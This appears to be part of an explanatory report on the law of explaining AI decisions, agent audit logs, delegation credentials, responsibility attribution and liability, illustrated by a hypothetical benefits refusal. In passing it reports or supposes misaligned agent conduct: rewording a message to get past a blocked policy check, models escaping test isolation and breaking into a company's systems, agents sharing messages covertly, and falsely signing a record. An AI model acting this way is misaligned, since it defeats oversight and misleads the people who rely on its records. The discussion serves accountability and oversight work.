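In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Benjamin Fresz and colleagues examined the GDPR, product safety and liability law, and company directors' duty to check that advice is plausible. They concluded that each area of law requires different qualities in an explanation and that existing methods do not fully meet the requirements of any of them. The methods fell furthest short in giving correct explanations and in estimating how reliable those explanations are.

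Sovrano and colleagues turned the AI Act's requirements into a score between 0 and 1. For Article 86, they decided that an explanation should be faithful, stable, short and somewhat resistant to manipulation, but need not cover the model's whole rationale. SHAP scored highest at 0.80, the average of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for simplicity. Anchors, which looks for simple rules, came second with 0.68.

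SHAP's lead depends heavily on a mark of four out of five for stability. As Hwang, Lee and colleagues found, SHAP's ranking of reasons for the same refusal can change completely when only the random sample changes. Stability counts fully in the robustness score and resistance to manipulation counts half. If SHAP received one out of five for stability, as LIME did, its robustness would be

(1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4

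and its overall score would fall to 0.67, about level with Anchors. Applying the same formula to the researchers' marks for DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals, also gives 0.67. The ranking is therefore a weak reason for a bank to prefer attributions to the kind of explanation that the CJEU suggested. Sovrano and colleagues themselves warn that a high score is not proof of compliance.

The scores also leave out half of what Article 86 requires. A deployer has to explain the AI system's role in the procedure, and no calculation on the model can reveal that. An adequate letter to someone in Marsh's position would have to cover at least these points:

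- An AI agent gathered her documents, found no recent payslip and took her income from an employer's return, with its date.
- A model scored the claim at 0.7, and the office refuses claims above 0.6 if an official agrees.
- The official saw the summary and the score but not the documents behind them.
- Income raised the score more than anything else.

SHAP could supply only the last item. The others come from the agent's log, the office's written procedure and an honest account of what its officials do.

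### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that the law needs a justification rather than an explanation. The German judgments illustrate the difference. The claimants wanted SCHUFA to explain the *Aussagekraft* of their scores, roughly how much the scores reveal about a person. The BGH held that the GDPR gives no right to this, because the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond the logic of one decision. Keller could thus learn that her bank deducts 10 points for a recent move. But she could not use Article 15 to make the bank show that people who have recently moved repay less often, which she would need to know to judge whether the rule is reasonable.

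According to Pfitzer, section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, may fill part of the gap. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report from the federation of German consumer organisations, calls it the first comprehensive statutory basis for scoring. A 2024 government draft would have required agencies to explain, on request, a score's *Aussagekraft* and the weighting of the criteria that most affect the score. The Dresden court had used almost the same words in its order against SCHUFA, and the BGH found them too vague to enforce. If similar words are now law, courts will have to give them a definite meaning.

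The reach of Górski's argument depends on who made the decision. A private bank may generally choose its customers as long as it does not discriminate unlawfully, so the law can require it to describe its reasons without requiring it to prove that they are good. A public office has no such freedom. Under the British housing benefit regulations, a claimant can ask within a month for a written statement of the reasons for a decision, whether a person or a machine made it, and can appeal to a tribunal. The office would have to tell Marsh which income it had counted and which rule allowed it to do so, rather than give her a bar chart of what raised her score. She would then see that it had counted a salary she no longer earned.

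## Records, agent identifiers and liability rules

The benefits office can tell Leila Marsh where her income figure came from only if it kept a record when the agent entered it. A tribunal can use that record to establish who gave the agent its task, what the agent did and who approved the result. This is often enough to decide who must correct a mistake or pay for it, even though the record does not make the model's reasoning any clearer.

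### What a usable record contains

A log can list every action an agent took and still be useless. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records a database query but not the search terms or the data that came back. For Marsh's first claim, a usable record would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and who set it | "Complete the income section", set by the benefits manager |
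| Inputs | Tenancy agreement and rent records; no recent payslip |
| Tool calls and results | Search of employers' returns; the salary found; the date of the return |
| Versions | The language model, the scoring model and the office's rules on that day |
| Outputs | The summary with its income figure; the score of 0.7 |
| Approval | The official's name, what her screen showed, and when she opened and approved the file |

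The order of events also matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats harm as the result of a sequence of steps, including what the agent retrieved and whom it consulted. Failed attempts belong in the sequence. If a policy check blocked an agent's first email and the agent reworded it, an auditor who sees only the second email cannot tell that the agent may have been working around the rule.

One missing field in a log can make it impossible to check whether an agent followed a rule, however many other entries the log has. Nian and colleagues prove this formally and call such a rule "undecidable" from the record. For example, if the office forbids the use of income figures more than three months old but the log never includes the date of a return, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed.

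The approval is harder to capture. Solozobov wants every decision record to cover human overrides, but concedes that the data cannot show whether a review was real or ceremonial. An approval four seconds after the file opened would be strong evidence of a ceremonial review, but one after ninety seconds would prove little either way.

Investigators who want to rerun a step, as in Shah's method, also need the random draws behind the model's choices. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, constructs a four-step process in which the first step is irrelevant and the second decisive. If an investigator redoes either step and reruns everything after it with new random draws, both steps appear to have an effect of −0.50, because redoing the first also changes the second by chance. If the investigator keeps the original draws, the first step's effect falls to zero and the second's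 stays at −0.50. Even then, the decisive step shows zero effect in about one run in ten, so a zero does not prove that a step was irrelevant.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and supervise its operation. Mahale points out that a provider could meet all these aims without recording which search or model step determined a particular decision.

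The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes the times of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. For benefits and credit systems, the provider decides how much detail to log. Mahale found that the European Commission's request for a technical standard on logging does not fill this gap, because it only refers back to Article 12. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, mentions one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development.

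The record-keeping duties apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. On Mahale's reading of the amended Act, the Article 86 right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, sixteen months before anyone has to keep the records that would support one.

Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An appeal can easily last longer than six months, so the logs of the disputed decision may be deleted while the technical documentation is still available. But the retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and an office whose appeals often take a year would struggle to justify deleting its logs after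 six months.

Complying with the logging duty may not be enough to show that human oversight worked. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can satisfy part of the duty without supporting a finding that someone could have intervened. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording each handover of authority and who owned the final decision.

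### Tracing an action to the person who authorised it

A log is also of limited use if nobody knows whose agent it describes, which was initially the case with the OpenClaw agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. Websites and people can use an identifier to recognize that they are dealing with an agent, and it can link to information about the system and whoever is responsible for it.

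An identifier does not show that anyone allowed the agent to do what it did. In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed authenticated delegation for this purpose, building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. At Marsh's office it might work as follows:

1. The benefits manager logs in and authorises the income agent to read claimants' documents and search employers' returns from the past three months. The agent may not send letters, and the permission expires on Friday.
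2. The office's login server writes these terms into a credential that names the manager and the agent, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered the terms.
3. The agent presents the credential each time it searches the register of returns.
4. The register checks the signature, the terms and the expiry date. It rejects a search for last year's return.
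5. The office and the register both log the request with the credential's number, so an investigator can trace it to the manager's grant.
6. If the agent passes work to a second agent, it also passes on a narrower credential that refers to the first.

This would have prevented Marsh's first refusal, but only because the manager limited the dates. If she had authorised searches of employers' returns without a date limit, every signature would have been valid and the old salary would still have reached the file. The trace would then lead to her, so the tribunal would at least have someone to question.

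Nian and colleagues note that South's credentials cover the moment of authorisation and not everything that happens afterwards.

### Audita

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine signed records with a calculation of responsibility. Each agent signs its messages, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. A recorder seals the messages in batches so that anyone can detect later changes. After a failure, the software discards messages whose effects never reached the outcome and tests what would have happened if the others had been different. Each remaining cause gets a degree of responsibility:

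ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a minimal set of messages that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is the set of other facts that the test must hold fixed. If changing one message would have been enough to prevent the harm, ρ is 1. If two agents each gave an order that was sufficient to cause the harm, both orders would have to change, and ρ is ½ for each agent. The degrees are not shares, so they need not add up to 1.

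Each of the office's three agents would score 1 for the misreading of Marsh's payslip, because a correct figure, an objection from the checking agent or no letter at all would have prevented the refusal. But Audita finds an agent at fault only if it also broke a duty that someone registered in advance. The drafting agent passed on an approved summary, so it would not be at fault. The reading agent would be at fault if its duty was to record weekly pay, but not if it only had to copy the total for the checking agent to convert. When Du and Chen changed only the registered duties, the finding of fault changed in about 70 per cent of incidents, so the hardest decision is left to whoever writes the duties.

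In tests on language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for a method based on Shapley values. The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen defined the correct answers using the theory of responsibility that Audita applies. The judge also named a single culprit, although at least 95 per cent of the failures had joint causes. The results from 300 simulated accidents in which nobody was at fault are more telling. Audita assigned no blame, while the judges always named someone, even when the prompt allowed the answer "NONE".

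Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the system exactly, agents influence one another only through recorded messages, and nobody steals a signing key. The first fails for many commercial models, which do not give identical results each time, so reruns provide only statistical evidence. The second can fail badly. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, report that an independent review found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share. When Du and Chen deliberately left 31 per cent of the coordination between agents unrecorded, Audita failed to attribute some of the responsibility but did not attribute any to the wrong party.

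All of this evidence comes from simulations and test systems. No one has yet tested Audita in a real dispute in which companies argue over the duties as well as the facts.

### Forged records, missing records and privacy

The simplest protection against tampering is a hash chain. Each log entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Signatures also let outsiders check who wrote an entry. In Du and Chen's tests, forged entries in an unsigned log framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, while the same forgeries had no effect on the signed log. Deletion is harder to prevent, but Audita flags the gap it leaves and gives a range for each agent's responsibility instead of a single number.

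Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, stress that a signature shows only who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since. A signed entry can therefore still be false. If Marsh's agent signed "no payslip found" without having looked, the signature would be valid. The office should therefore also keep logs from the document store and the register, where the agent cannot edit them.

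The delay from logging is small. One system that Nian and colleagues describe checks and signs each tool call in a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. Analysis can take longer. Audita's computing time doubles with each additional possible cause, and it can produce exact results within one second only for up to about eight causes.

Loss of privacy is the more serious drawback. A full record contains Marsh's pay and tenancy agreement and shows how fast each official works. Chan and colleagues recognised that visibility measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data. The office could keep only fingerprints of the documents in its log and store the documents in the case file, under stricter access controls. It should not log the fingerprint of a single number such as Marsh's income, because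 someone could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible income until one matched.

### Singapore's division of duties

Someone also has to keep these records and act on them. In January 2026 Singapore's government published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. As Tibebu and Shemtaga summarise it, organisations should limit risks through design, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the framework also lists traceability and auditability as requirements.

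The organisation that deploys an agent has the central role. Its leaders set the agent's goals and limits, its product team tests and monitors the agent, and its security staff control access. Its contracts should specify what model developers and other suppliers must do, for example on security and performance. Users must use the agent properly, but the deployer must first tell them what the agent can do, what data it can access and whom to contact when something goes wrong.

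In Marsh's city, this would make the manager responsible for the agent's limits and contractually require the integrator to pass on the date of each income figure. Marsh is not a user in this sense, since she never chose the agent or gave it instructions. She needs rights against the city, which a voluntary framework does not create.

### Liability without proof of fault

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does create rights, but not for someone in Marsh's position. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products.

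Suppose an insulin pump uses an AI model to set doses, and a patient is hospitalised with dangerously low blood sugar. He has to prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the product causes. The manufacturer Matthias describes could therefore not avoid liability simply by showing that it could not predict what its machine would learn. It might still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict that defence.

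The directive also makes the patient's case easier to prove. If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the dosing log, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the pump was defective if the manufacturer refuses, or if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The preamble applies the second presumption to products that lack legally required logging.

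The patient may still be unable to prove his case after reading the log, because the model is too complex. If the difficulty is excessive, he need only show that a defect, or its causal link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. The patient does not have to explain how the model works. The directive does not define "excessive" or "likely" precisely, so much will depend on how judges interpret them.

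The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It is aimed at manufacturers and others in the supply chain rather than deployers. It would not cover a refused benefit, even in the EU. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including claims against deployers, by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, which leaves such claims largely to national law.

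### Moffatt and Mobley

Courts can also use older law to hold deployers and vendors responsible. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission", found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

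Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any. It found the airline liable because the answer appeared on the airline's website, the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the defendant is the software vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and got none. One rejection arrived at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability, which Workday denies. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent" (in the legal sense of someone who acts for another), because they had allegedly delegated the task of rejecting candidates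 to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim.

Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. But under the first, a vendor that in effect makes a decision for its customers may itself have to defend that decision. The vendor in Marsh's case would reply that it supplied only a score and that the office chose the cut-off of 0.6.

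### Who pays and who answers

Liability rules can determine who pays without requiring anyone to explain what happened. An insurer may compensate a patient without questioning an engineer, and a settlement may keep the evidence secret. Moffatt received compensation, but he did not learn why the chatbot was wrong or how many other passengers it had misled. Compensating every victim can therefore leave open what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call accountability gaps.

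Some rules make compensation easier by avoiding the question of who did what. Tibebu and Shemtaga point to joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several defendants. This is fair to the victim, who cannot be expected to work out which company in a supply chain caused the harm. The companies can then argue among themselves about their shares of the loss, often in private.

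The objection is weaker when a case reaches court. The duty to disclose evidence can force a company to hand over records it would rather keep private, and judges usually publish their reasons. But most claims never reach court, and many people have too little at stake to bring one.

Naming a person in the record is a more direct remedy. The format that Kainan and Hershman propose requires every record to identify an accountable owner, but makes naming the reviewers optional. This could easily create another moral crumple zone if the office listed the official who has ninety seconds per file as the owner. The owner should be someone who can change the agent's permissions and switch it off. In Marsh's case, that is the manager who signed the grant. The tribunal could ask the manager why she allowed searches of old returns. She might have a good answer, and Marsh might be owed only her unpaid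 benefit, but someone with the power to change the system would have had to defend it.
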